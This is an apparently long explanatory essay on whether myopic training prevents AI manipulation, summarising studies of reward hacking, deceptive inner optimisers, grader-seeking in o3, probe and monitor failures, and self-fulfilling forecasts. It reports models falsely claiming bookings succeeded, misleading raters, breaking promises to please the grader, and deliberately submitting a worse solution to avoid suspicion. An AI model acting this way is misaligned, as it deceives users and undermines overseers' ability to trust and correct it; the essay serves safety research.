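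The other two settings had two replies per conversation. Users rated each reply, but the training method added the ratings together and reinforced every reply in conversations with high totals, so a reply could get credit for a later rating.

In one of these settings, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel. The false claim earned a good rating immediately, so scoring each reply separately would probably have reinforced it too. In the remaining setting, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic, users wondered whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience in the simulation and could give higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. Some of the reward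 came from a later rating, which myopic training would have ignored.

The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm over one or two. But training was unstable at that length, and they expect better long-horizon methods to make manipulation more effective, so the result provides little evidence about how much harm a longer horizon adds. The experiment does show that a model can learn severe manipulation with a horizon of one reply.

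Williams and colleagues also asked a chatbot from the therapy setting to write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, though it was often willing to manipulate people for their supposed benefit. In rare cases it openly stated a harmful motive. Although the training included no written reasoning, it seems to have changed the chatbot's justifications along with its behaviour. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model chooses its replies, so it can't show whether the chatbot intended to manipulate anyone.

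The obvious weakness of these experiments is that the users were simulated, and the designers chose what those users would reward. Wen and colleagues used human raters, though in a setting with lower stakes. Williams and colleagues also found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the effect isn't limited to one small model.

### How far text can move people

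Both studies used models that are weak by 2026 standards. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, can be. The researchers told the models to persuade people instead of training them on ratings, so the results show how much models can influence people, but not whether training on ratings would teach them to do it.

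Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI shifted their views by about 14 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. This effect was 8.2 points larger than that of ordinary participants and 4.6 points larger than that of elite debaters, who included four world champions and had prepared in advance. The debaters then studied the AI in two four-hour sessions, but were still 4.1 points less persuasive. In a separate study with real money, AI increased donations to a charity by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

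Five to ten months later, the shift among people who returned for the follow-up had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about lasting changes of opinion, but a rater usually scores a report soon after reading it, when the effect is near its peak.

Participants also rated their conversation partners, which is closer to scoring the quality of a text, as a rater does, than agreeing with a policy is. Partly to find out why AI was so persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some models to human message lengths and writing speeds. Checkable factual claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to about 12, and participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points.

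The accuracy of the claims made little difference to the participants. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had made things up. If the foundation's rater judges the same way, a report with twenty shaky facts could outscore one with five solid ones, and training would reinforce the use of shaky facts.

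The conversations ran for a median of six exchanges, so an early message could make a later one more persuasive. The study therefore doesn't isolate the effect of a single message. But a long report can contain as many claims as a whole conversation, and the rater can't interrupt it.

### Whether single-output effects are easier to catch

Farquhar and colleagues think single-step hacks are often easier to catch than multi-step ones, for several reasons. A sequence of steps gives an agent more strategies to choose from, and its early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones. A long sequence can also reach situations that no evaluator has seen before. The researchers also suspect that several steps, each responding to the one before, are harder to judge than a single step of similar length.

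The experiments give this argument some support. Williams and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to look for harmful replies. It identified them fairly well in the therapy and political settings, where one reply received one score, and poorly in the two settings with longer conversations. But the one-reply settings also had the most blatant behaviour, since encouraging a theft is easier to recognise than discouraging a trip. The difference in detection could therefore be due to the number of steps, the subtlety of the manipulation, or both.

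Williams and colleagues also tried filtering the training data, removing every conversation that the judge model flagged as harmful, but the chatbot sometimes still learned harmful behaviour. In the therapy and political settings, it learned from borderline replies that the judge had let through and went on to produce clearly harmful ones. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to notice. Mixing safety examples into training did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the data.

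Standard public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the problem too, with the manipulative chatbots scoring no worse than the original. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the difference disappeared because the benchmarks contained nothing that resembled those users. The added safety examples improved the benchmark scores even where the harmful behaviour remained.

The human raters in Wen and colleagues' experiments did worse still. Each had a single output to check, a clear question about whether it was correct, and a financial incentive to judge accurately. Depending on the task, between 71% and 90% of them made more errors after the model's training than before. Wen and colleagues point out that developers who check a few examples by hand can make the same mistakes and conclude that the model has improved.

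Examining the model's internal activity didn't help either. Earlier work used a probe, a small classifier applied to this activity, to detect a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code on a cue. The probe scored 99.3%, where guessing would score 50%. An improved version did little better than guessing on the models that had learned to mislead raters through ordinary training.

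These failures don't refute Farquhar and colleagues' comparison. Single-output persuasion could be hard to detect and manipulation spread over many outputs even harder, and neither team compared the two for equally skilled manipulators. But designers who use MONA rely on being able to deal with single-step hacks, which could be too hard to detect even if multi-step manipulation is harder. Farquhar and colleagues suggest combining MONA with scalable oversight, which uses AI systems to help people evaluate outputs. Wen and colleagues note that most of those techniques haven't been tested on subtle, misleading errors.

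### Whether smaller outputs help

Designers could also score smaller pieces of work. If the rater scores each section of a report as she receives it, persuasion that spans two sections becomes multi-output manipulation, which myopic training doesn't reinforce.

The assistant can still persuade the rater within each section. She may be better at spotting mistakes in a short text, but the assistant still benefits if confidence hides some of them. Suppose she now accepts 10% of wrong plain sections and 20% of wrong confident ones, with the other numbers unchanged. The expected scores are 0.58 for plain writing and 0.62 for confident writing. Confident writing has lost two thirds of its advantage, but training still favours it. Using shorter sections removes the incentive only if it makes her equally good at catching mistakes in plain and confident writing.

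Hackenburg and colleagues' limit on messages gives a rough idea of how persuasive short texts can be. Unlimited messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while limited ones averaged 55 words and took about a minute and a half. The limit lowered the models' persuasive effect by 4.2 points, to the level of the coached debaters, who shifted opinions by 9.7 points. Messages about 80% shorter therefore kept roughly 70% of the effect, though the limit changed speed as well as length. The conversations still ran for about six exchanges, so a single 55-word message would presumably have a much smaller effect.

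Training for shorter outputs can also steer a model towards a different weakness in the evaluator. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that reward models have several biases, such as favouring length, confidence or flattery, and that correcting one can push the model being trained towards another. To demonstrate this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama on single replies, using a reward model and a length penalty. They repeated each condition with four random seeds.

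| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average reply length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The replies became shorter, as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate. Its multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who checked only that might have missed the damage. Lamparth and colleagues link this result to hedging. A length penalty discourages qualifications, and reward models tend to treat their absence as confidence.

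The experiment provides only limited evidence about smaller outputs. Training on the same reward model without the length penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so a reward model doesn't always select for overconfidence by itself. The experiment does show that pressure to be brief can make a model overconfident, but a designer could score each paragraph separately without applying that pressure.

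Brevity may be linked to sycophancy too. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit users who had described a personal conflict and whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the prompt. This is only a correlation, and it didn't appear reliably when the models gave a simple verdict. In the training experiment, the length penalty had no significant effect on how often the model gave in to users.

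Lamparth and colleagues prove that developers can't, in general, detect such shifts by testing the corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test answers, which differ only in the model that training starts from. The optimal trained model is different in each case. In one, the correction succeeds without side effects. In another, it improves quality but strengthens a different bias. In the other two, quality falls, and in one of these the model also shifts to another bias. No score based on the shared test answers can distinguish these outcomes, even if developers know the true quality of every answer.

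They do differ in how the models behave after training. Developers can train one model with the correction and one without it, then compare the accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy of the two models' outputs. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with enough evidence of this kind to show that it had removed one bias without strengthening another. If the foundation switched from long reports to short sections, it would need to make the same comparison, with someone checking the facts independently of the rater's scores.

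## Does scoring outputs separately produce a model that ignores the future?

Myopic training and time-limited myopia could work together against manipulation across several outputs. Whether designers can get both depends on whether myopic training tends to produce time-limited myopia. Demski's *Partial Agency* contains the main argument that it does.

### Who pays and who benefits

Demski starts with supervised learning, in which a network learns from questions with known answers. Demski argues that training usually won't favour answering one question slightly worse in a way that makes the next much easier, even if this would lower the network's total error. The update after the first question weakens whatever patterns in the network caused the worse answer, while the update after the second strengthens whatever patterns produced the better answer to the easier question, which may be different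 ones.

In the padded report example, padding lowers the assistant's score by 1 point this week and raises it by 2 next week. Suppose one pattern in the assistant's network writes the padding. If no other pattern can exploit the rater's new standard, the padding pattern gains 2 points and loses 1. If it shares the gain equally with one other pattern, it gains 1 and loses 1. If it shares with three others, it gains 0.5 and loses 1, so training gradually removes it. The other three gain 0.5 each and lose nothing, and Demski compares such patterns to parasites. Once the padding stops, their gains disappear too.

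Demski admits the same patterns might happen to do both jobs, but considers this fragile. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't have the problem, because it tracks which earlier actions helped and credits the padding with next week's 2 points.

### The stop-gradient picture

Demski compares this to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. A player's strategy affects the result through the player's own moves and through the responses of other players who know the strategy. The equilibrium calculation optimises the player's moves while holding those responses fixed. In the game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, a driver with a reputation for going straight can do better than this calculation suggests.

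The same thing can happen in learning. Let p be the amount of padding in this week's report, from 0 to 1, and q the amount in last week's. This week's mark is then

7 − p + 2q

The same habits produce both reports, so in the long run p equals q and the mark is 7 + p. An algorithm that counted both effects would increase the padding to its maximum and reach 8. With a stop-gradient, the algorithm holds q fixed, so it counts only the −p, removes the padding and stays at 7. This loses a point, but Demski thinks it is often exactly what designers want, as with the forecaster who could start a bank run.

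He also thinks that learning is episodic by default, because a system can only learn by doing roughly the same thing many times and getting feedback each time. Some reinforcement learning algorithms reset the environment after each attempt. Others typically assume that the agent will eventually return to a similar situation, and discount later rewards until they hardly matter. Either way, attempts are treated as separate, and effects that carry over from one to the next earn little or no credit. Demski therefore tentatively suggested that selection processes encourage this partial kind of optimisation unless someone arranges otherwise, though he did not claim that every learning algorithm produces it.

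Shah attributed the effect to the assumption that data points are independent, which leaves an algorithm no way to credit one answer for changing the next question. Demski first agreed, then decided that the assumption wasn't essential. His counterexample was Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that weighs all computable hypotheses by their simplicity and past accuracy, and doesn't assume independence. A hypothesis that used its weight to make future data more predictable would lose accuracy by doing so. A rival that only predicted the easier data would gain weight relative to it, until the first hypothesis had too little weight to influence the data.

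### Models the argument doesn't cover

The argument doesn't rule out Wei Dai's model that overwrites its own recorded error, because the model benefits immediately and parasites can't share the benefit. Another commenter said they would be very surprised to see such a model, because training tends to favour simple aims and caring about a memory cell takes detailed knowledge of the computer. Similarly, caring about one's DNA takes some knowledge of biology, and evolution gave people simpler aims, such as avoiding pain. Dai replied that with varied data and enough training, a model that cared about the cell would eventually get a lower error than one with a simpler aim, though a deceptive model might appear first.

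A third commenter described how the aim might shift. A model could start out aiming to give accurate answers, then learn that a certain memory cell always holds the same value as the accurate answer. Some of its motivation might transfer to the cell. If training continued, the cell would be a better target than accuracy, because it also records the mistakes in human labels.

Hubinger suggested that a far-sighted model might behave myopically in training, either because it discounts the future heavily or because it is deceptive. He also suspected that far-sighted algorithms are often simpler, since it is mathematically odd to optimise through one channel and ignore another, and that training might therefore favour them. Demski answered that if training discourages manipulation, manipulators should lose in the end, however simple they are. This argument applies to a model that is penalised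 for manipulating during training. A deceptive model that waits until after training avoids the penalty, so competing models have no advantage over it.

Shah doubted that the training incentives would keep a capable reasoner myopic. A model that was really trying to maximise something over the whole future could follow the same arguments as the people discussing it, notice that it had influence it wasn't using, and start using it.

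Demski had already acknowledged that his argument is limited by the possibility of an inner optimiser, a part of the network that searches for ways to achieve a goal of its own. If one emerges, all the training updates can strengthen that single structure, and rival patterns may lack the information to exploit its strategy. An inner optimiser can also respond myopically to every training example while holding long-term values, or have short-sighted values that differ widely from what its designers wanted. Demski claimed only that designers can encourage partial optimisation while the rules of the game stay intact. By the time of Ngo's 2020 essay, Ngo, Shah and Demski all doubted that myopic training leads to myopic cognition.

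### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

Even a model's behaviour can fail to be myopic. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) presents a small test in which an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, so its reward depends on both its current move and its last one.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
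| **Defected last time** | −0.5 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last time** | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more at the current step but lowers the reward at the next step by a full point. An agent that always defects averages −0.5, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperating therefore has the same payoff structure as padding a report, at half the scale. With a discount factor of zero, the agent should learn to defect, and it passes the test if it does.

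Agents that learned by a standard policy-gradient method nearly always passed. The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At set intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best-performing 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still had a discount factor of zero, but large populations with short intervals often ended up cooperating. A second test, in which deliberately mispredicting one number made another easier to predict later, gave a similar result for supervised learning.

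The same could happen at the foundation. Suppose it trains several assistants myopically, each with its own rater, and after ten weeks copies the one with the highest total score. An honest assistant earns 70 points. One that pads every report earns 6 in the first week and 8 in each of the other nine, totaling 78. Selection between assistants therefore rewards padding, even though the weekly updates discourage it.

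Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through copies of the environment. If the foundation's assistants changed raters every week, a lone padder would get 6 each time, and the honest assistant that followed it would get 9. In effect, rotation creates the parasites in Demski's argument by letting some learners benefit from others' sacrifices. One commenter on *Partial Agency* had expected evolutionary algorithms to favour far-sighted models, but withdrew the argument after realising that other members of the population could enjoy the benefits. Without rotation, though, each learner in population-based training keeps the benefits of its own sacrifices.

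Rotation reduced cooperation to near the usual level in the simple tests, but cooperation was still as high as 20% with ten learners and selection after every step.

Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, sometimes failed even without a population of agents selected over longer periods. An agent that usually repeats its last action mostly gets −0.5 for defecting after defecting and 0 for cooperating after cooperating, so cooperation can look about as good as defection. When the agent started with one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and a first state that counted as cooperation, it learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Otherwise, it always learned to defect. Setting the discount factor to zero is therefore fairly reliable in this test, but not guaranteed to work.

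A third experiment simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article increased a user type's interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each and scored the recommenders on how accurately they predicted clicks. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests more and shifted the mix of users faster. The extra change appeared only at accuracies above 60%, and context swapping didn't help. Because the influence on users was built into the simulation, the experiment shows that a second layer of selection can increase that influence.

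The experiments show that a myopic objective inside a larger training process can produce behaviour that increases later reward. They don't demonstrate foresight. In the prisoner's dilemma, the whole policy is a single number that sets the probability of defecting, or in Q-learning a pair of estimated values, so the agent can't consider the future.

### Far sight that raises the current score

Myopic training could also favour far-sighted cognition directly, if that cognition improved the current score. Hubinger's argument begins with a short-sighted model that has the wrong goal. Suppose the foundation's assistant wants to promote one programme, slants this week's report and gets a 5. If a small change made it care about next year, it might write an honest report to hide its preference and avoid correction, and get an 8. Training on this week's mark alone would then reinforce the change.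 Correcting the goal would also raise the mark, but training might reach the far-sighted version first because it takes a smaller change, especially if the right goal is complicated. The argument applies only if the model already understands how training would alter it, so it is more of a concern for capable models.

Training on approval can also produce a model that considers the future. If the rater scores reports by how much good she expects them to do over several years, the assistant can score well by learning to make the same forecast. It may then choose reports for their expected consequences years later, because training rewarded that method of choosing. This can happen without deception or an unusual goal. It is close to what designers of approval-based training ask for, so myopic cognition would be strange to expect when the evaluator looks far ahead.

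Other suggested routes to a model that cares about the future are more speculative. A goal with no time limit may be simpler for a network to represent than one that ends when the rater scores the output. A model that has learned to imitate people may adopt a persona with long-term plans. An outsider could also offer a myopic assistant useful data this week in return for a favour next month, and the assistant would have to take next month into account to make a credible promise.

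### Preparing for later words

Language models provide more direct evidence about what networks do internally. Ordinary pre-training isn't myopic across tokens, even though it scores a model on each one separately. The model's calculations at one token remain available when it predicts later ones. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) point out in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* that errors at later tokens therefore also affect how training adjusts the earlier calculations. As a result, a model can learn to do work at one token that is useful only for later ones.

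Wu and colleagues call this pre-caching. Their alternative explanation is breadcrumbs, where the calculations that help with the current token happen to help with later ones too. To distinguish the two, they trained myopic models by switching off the updates from later tokens, which is Demski's stop-gradient applied within a text. The difference in performance between ordinary models and these myopic ones, the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching helps. They also proved that this training produces a model that optimises only for the present, given a frozen past, but the proof relies on smoothness and convexity conditions that neural networks don't generally meet.

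In an artificial task, the right answer at a few positions depended on a difficult function of each of the ten previous inputs. A small network could do well only by calculating the function for each input as it arrived and storing the result. Even when only 1% of positions needed the stored results, so that about 90% of the results were never used, the network learned to calculate and store them under ordinary training. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for always answering zero.

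This is some of the best evidence that cutting off credit for later outputs can change what a network does internally. On real text, Wu and colleagues found little pre-caching in small models such as GPT-2, but it increased with model size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters. Preparing a calculation for later use is still very different from trying to bring about a later result. The text in pre-training is already fixed, so a model can't reduce its loss by choosing a word that makes the next one easier to predict.

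When writing text, models do sometimes choose words to prepare for later ones. In a 2025 study on the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" was active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed it, the model changed the words leading up to the rhyme and ended with "habit". They also inserted representations of "rabbit" or "green" while the model was completing 25 other poems, and it ended the line with the inserted word in 70% of cases.

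These interventions are much stronger evidence of planning than a coherent paragraph is. A researcher may find a future word in a network's activity even if the network doesn't use that information. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore counts a site as causally active only if replacing its contents redirects the rhyme. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) similarly counts a model as planning only if its representation of the future word influences the words leading up to it. Otherwise the model may be improvising, choosing the rhyme only when it reaches that word.

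Larger models seem more likely to plan ahead by this standard. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that altering the planned rhyme changed the intermediate words more than random sampling did in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports a simpler kind of planning in 23 models answering questions, which chose an article such as "a" or "an" to suit the answer that would follow. How far ahead models plan varies with the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found plans that mostly covered the next few tokens in one setting, and longer plans where the task rewarded working backwards from the end.

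The foundation scores a whole report as one output, so an assistant that plans its last sentence while writing its first is still planning within that output. The poem studies show that language models can choose words to prepare for later ones, and that they learn to do so from training that scores tokens one at a time but shares credit between them. The studies don't test what happens when training blocks that sharing, or whether a model plans beyond the end of the text it is writing.

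### Whether models aim at the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research studied what models aim at when they write. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader (their term for an automatic evaluator) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Scores alone can't distinguish such a model from one that pursues what its developers intend, so the researchers changed the models' beliefs.

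They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and training manuals, and trained two copies of a model on them. For one copy, the documents said that the grader preferred one style of programming and the developer preferred the opposite. For the other, they reversed the preferences. If G is the grader, D the developer and f the style, the measure is

rate of f when G prefers f and D doesn't − rate of f when D prefers f and G doesn't

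A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. The main analysis uses log-odds instead of plain rates so that styles can be compared even if a model already uses them almost always or almost never. The authorities have to conflict because, in early trials with only one authority, models assumed that the others agreed with it, and the researchers couldn't tell whom a model was trying to please.

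The method mostly identified the right authority in models deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

Højmark and colleagues then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during the run, while its preferences between other authorities changed much less. The growth was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

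They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed it to finish the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version showed a similarly large difference on a task about falsifying records. Training that taught a model to cheat on tests also increased its preference for the grader. On one programming style, the average difference rose from 33 to 86 points for the open model gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for another, Kimi K2.5. But reward hacking doesn't require reward-seeking. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that a model can skip difficult tests out of habit, without considering what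 the grader wants.

This counts somewhat against the confident reply to Wei Dai. The o3 versions learned to pursue what the grader rewards, against their developers' stated wishes, although they didn't tamper with a memory cell. Their behavior is also discouraging for channel-limited myopia.

The study doesn't settle how far ahead the models look, because its definition covers both a model that wants a high score for its own sake and one that wants the score so that training will leave its other goals intact. Only the first can have time-limited myopia, since the second is planning for the future. Individual cases can be just as ambiguous. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report of a Claude Mythos model that had gained access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model might have been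 protecting its current score or avoiding trouble later.

### A test for foresight beyond the score

None of these experiments trains a capable assistant both with and without credit for later outputs, and then checks whether later consequences affect its choices. The method of contrasting beliefs could be adapted to do so:

1. Developers train two copies of an assistant on the same series of reports. One gets credit only for each report's own mark, and the other also gets credit for later marks. They don't select between assistants by long-run totals.
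2. They make two versions of each trained copy. Documents tell one version that praising a certain measure raises next week's mark, and tell the other that it has no effect. Both learn that it leaves this week's mark unchanged.
3. They compare how often the two versions praise the measure. They then repeat the comparison with documents that say the praise lowers this week's mark by various amounts.

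If the copy with myopic training ignores next week, its two versions should praise the measure equally often. If they differ even when praise doesn't lower the current mark, the model is taking later marks into account. The versions where praise does lower the current mark would show how much of it the model gives up for later ones.

A second pair of documents could separate the two kinds of reward-seeking. Both would state that the rater gives marks, but one would add that the marks still change the model, and the other that training has ended. A model that seeks marks for their own sake should try equally hard in both cases, while one that seeks them to protect another goal would have less reason to please the rater once training had ended.

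Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because the assistant might not have recalled the documents while writing. To check that the test can detect planning across reports, developers would need to run it on a model deliberately trained to plan that way. The result would also apply only to the kinds of task they tried. A difference could also come from a short-sighted assistant that bargains with its copies. To rule that out, researchers would have to find the assistant's representation of next week's mark, suppress it as they did with "rabbit", and see whether this week's report changes.

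## Does the model's aim matter more than its short sight?

Suppose that test found that the foundation's assistant ignores next week's mark. It would still have an aim for this week's report, which might be to win the rater's approval, to write what a particular person would write, or to predict something accurately. All three aims are compatible with time-limited myopia, but only the first refers to the rater's opinion of the report and so gives the assistant a direct reason to persuade her. The other two can still lead to manipulation indirectly.

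### Copying an overseer who never sees the answer

Hubinger used imitation to answer Ngo's argument about the propaganda novel. That argument needs an evaluator who reads each paragraph and forecasts where it leads. In the training Hubinger preferred, nobody does this:

1. An overseer and the model receive the same question.
2. The overseer writes an answer without looking at the model's.
3. A program measures the distance between the two answers.
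4. The training algorithm adjusts the model to reduce that distance.

The overseer may think hard about what her own answer will lead to years later. But she never estimates what the model's answer will achieve, so the model can't gain by influencing such an estimate.

Suppose the distance between two reports is the number of claims that appear in only one of them. A plain report by the assistant might differ from the rater's own by four claims. If the assistant adds three claims praising her judgement, the distance rises to seven, because she doesn't praise herself in her report. The same praise might have raised her mark from 7 to 9 if she had been scoring the report. But imitation also copies her mistakes. If she already believes in the worthless measure of programme quality, her own report will use it, and so will the assistant's.

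One person's answers would be a weak target to imitate, so Hubinger had in mind a more ambitious scheme called imitative amplification. The model first learns to imitate a person. The person then answers harder questions with help from copies of the model, and the model learns to imitate those answers. If every round succeeded, the target would approach HCH. Hubinger argued that this guarantee no longer holds if the person scores the model's answers instead of writing their own.

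He also wanted the imitator to be short-sighted. A model that tried to minimise its distance over many episodes would have a reason to give simpler answers now to make its job easier later. An aim that looks harmless could therefore lead to multi-output manipulation. For example, the foundation's assistant might leave awkward evidence out of this week's report so that the rater, who builds on it, writes something easier to copy next week.

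Ngo argued that a competitive myopic agent needs a supervisor who can predict long-term results accurately. Hubinger disagreed, citing a model that only tries to match HCH, but Shah didn't see why the two claims conflicted. HCH presumably chooses its answers because it expects them to serve long-term goals, which would make it the accurate supervisor that Ngo asked for. That seems right, but imitation then moves the difficulty to the overseer, who has to be able to produce a good rocket design, whereas an overseer who gives approval only has to recognise one.

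Demski thought the kind of error matters too. Independent mistakes in HCH's answers to different questions would be tolerable, but a wrong conclusion about human values could be as bad as the errors of ordinary reinforcement learning if it spread through many of the copies' calculations.

Training on distance also doesn't guarantee that the model aims at imitation. One participant in the discussion asked what would favour a model that aims to "get as close to HCH as possible" over one that has simply adopted HCH's goals. Copying the overseer's thought processes would help a model copy her answers, so both kinds of model could do well. Hubinger thought they would still differ, because an imitator reproduces even the odd habits of whatever it imitates, while a model that pursues the goal directly has no reason to. Training would teach both models any odd habits that appear in the training data,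 so the difference might appear only on new questions.

Shah doubted that replacing a human judge with a program would help on its own, since he didn't know how to build a program that could evaluate a manipulative action without being manipulated. A program that counts shared claims is hard to corrupt, but it treats a reworded claim as an error. A language model that compares meanings would handle rewording, but the assistant might learn to fool it.

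### Forecasts that make themselves true

Events determine the score of an assistant that aims to predict accurately, so it seems to have even less to gain from the rater's opinion, but its forecasts can change those events. Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, published in 2019 shortly after *Partial Agency*, is an informal story about this problem in systems built to predict. Credit scoring is a real example. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* quotes Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who point out that a bad score raises the cost of borrowing, which makes insolvency more likely.

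Suppose the assistant publishes the probability p that a bank will fail. The higher p is, the more depositors withdraw their money, so the true probability becomes 0.1 + 0.8p. If the assistant publishes 50%, the true probability becomes 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the forecast is correct. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) calls such a forecast a fixed point, meaning that it equals the forecaster's belief given that the forecaster has made that forecast.

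Suppose also that the penalty is (outcome − p)², where the outcome is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. This is a proper scoring rule, which means that an honest forecast has the best expected score as long as forecasts don't affect events. In this example they do, and the expected penalty works out as

0.1 + 0.6p − 0.6p²

The honest forecast of 50% has an expected penalty of 0.25, while forecasts of 0% and 100% each have an expected penalty of 0.1. An assistant that minimises the penalty would therefore announce either that the bank can't fail or that it certainly will. The first forecast would make the true probability of failure 10% and the second would make it 90%, so both would be wrong. The 2023 paper proves that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, forecasts can influence events in such a way that the best-scoring forecast is not a fixed point, even when exactly one fixed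 point exists.

Training may not find the best-scoring forecast. If each round fits the forecast to the failure rate that followed the previous forecast, and treats that rate as fixed, a forecast of 20% becomes 26%, then 31%, then 35%, and approaches 50%. The paper shows that repeated retraining of this kind leads to fixed points or close to them, as do several other setups, including prediction markets. The retraining resembles Demski's stop-gradient because the forecaster gets no credit for its influence on the bank. The final forecast is honest and nobody intended harm, but the bank now has a 50% chance of failing.

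There can also be several fixed points. Suppose a bank fails 98% of the time if depositors panic and 5% of the time if they stay calm, and they panic if the forecast chance of failure is above 50%. Forecasts of 5% and 98% are then both honest. Their expected penalties are about 0.048 and 0.020, so an assistant that cares about its score should prefer the panic, because it makes the outcome more predictable.

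Time-limited myopia doesn't prevent this, because the score arrives after the depositors have reacted. The wording of an answer can have the same effect as a number. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* warns that an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, may phrase an answer so that it comes true. But people who ask about future risks usually want a warning that they can prove wrong by acting on it.

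### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

One remedy is to make sure that an answer can't influence anything before the system scores it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a counterfactual oracle, which works as follows:

1. The oracle answers a question about some future quantity, such as a company's profit.
2. A random event occasionally erases the answer before anyone can read it.
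3. If the answer survives, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and people then read the answer.
4. If the event erases the answer, an automatic system waits for the true figure and scores the answer against it.

The reward could be −I × (F − o)², where F is the true figure, o is the oracle's answer, and I is 1 if the answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise. An answer that people read always gets a reward of zero, so the oracle can't gain by influencing them. Its best strategy is to give the expected value of F if nobody sees the answer.

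Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published forecast, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of the original figure plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on erased answers but not on published ones. It learned to predict 6 for a company that would earn 6 without a published forecast, but publishing that prediction raised the profit to 7.8. A forecaster that kept retraining on published answers would approach 10.5, the fixed point. The training that removes the counterfactual oracle's incentive to change the world therefore also makes its forecasts inaccurate when people read them.

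This is no loss for some questions, such as how many people will die of malaria if nobody acts on the assistant's report. But the method works only for questions that an automatic system can score, and only if the assistant can't manipulate that system. If the question is whether a treatment works, people have to test the treatment even when the answer has been erased and they haven't seen it. They also can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might anticipate this and predict a world that the second one influences. And the oracle learns only from the rare erased answers. In a variant from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, the erasures happen only in the imaginary world that the oracle uses for planning.

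Hubinger's imitation scheme follows the same principle. The foundation could hide one report in twenty from the rater, have her research the question herself, and train the assistant on the distance between her report and the hidden one. She could use the other nineteen reports, but the assistant would not be trained on them. Hubinger objected to letting the overseer see a model's output before giving feedback, partly because the setup would then no longer resemble a counterfactual oracle.

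### Judging one action while taking another

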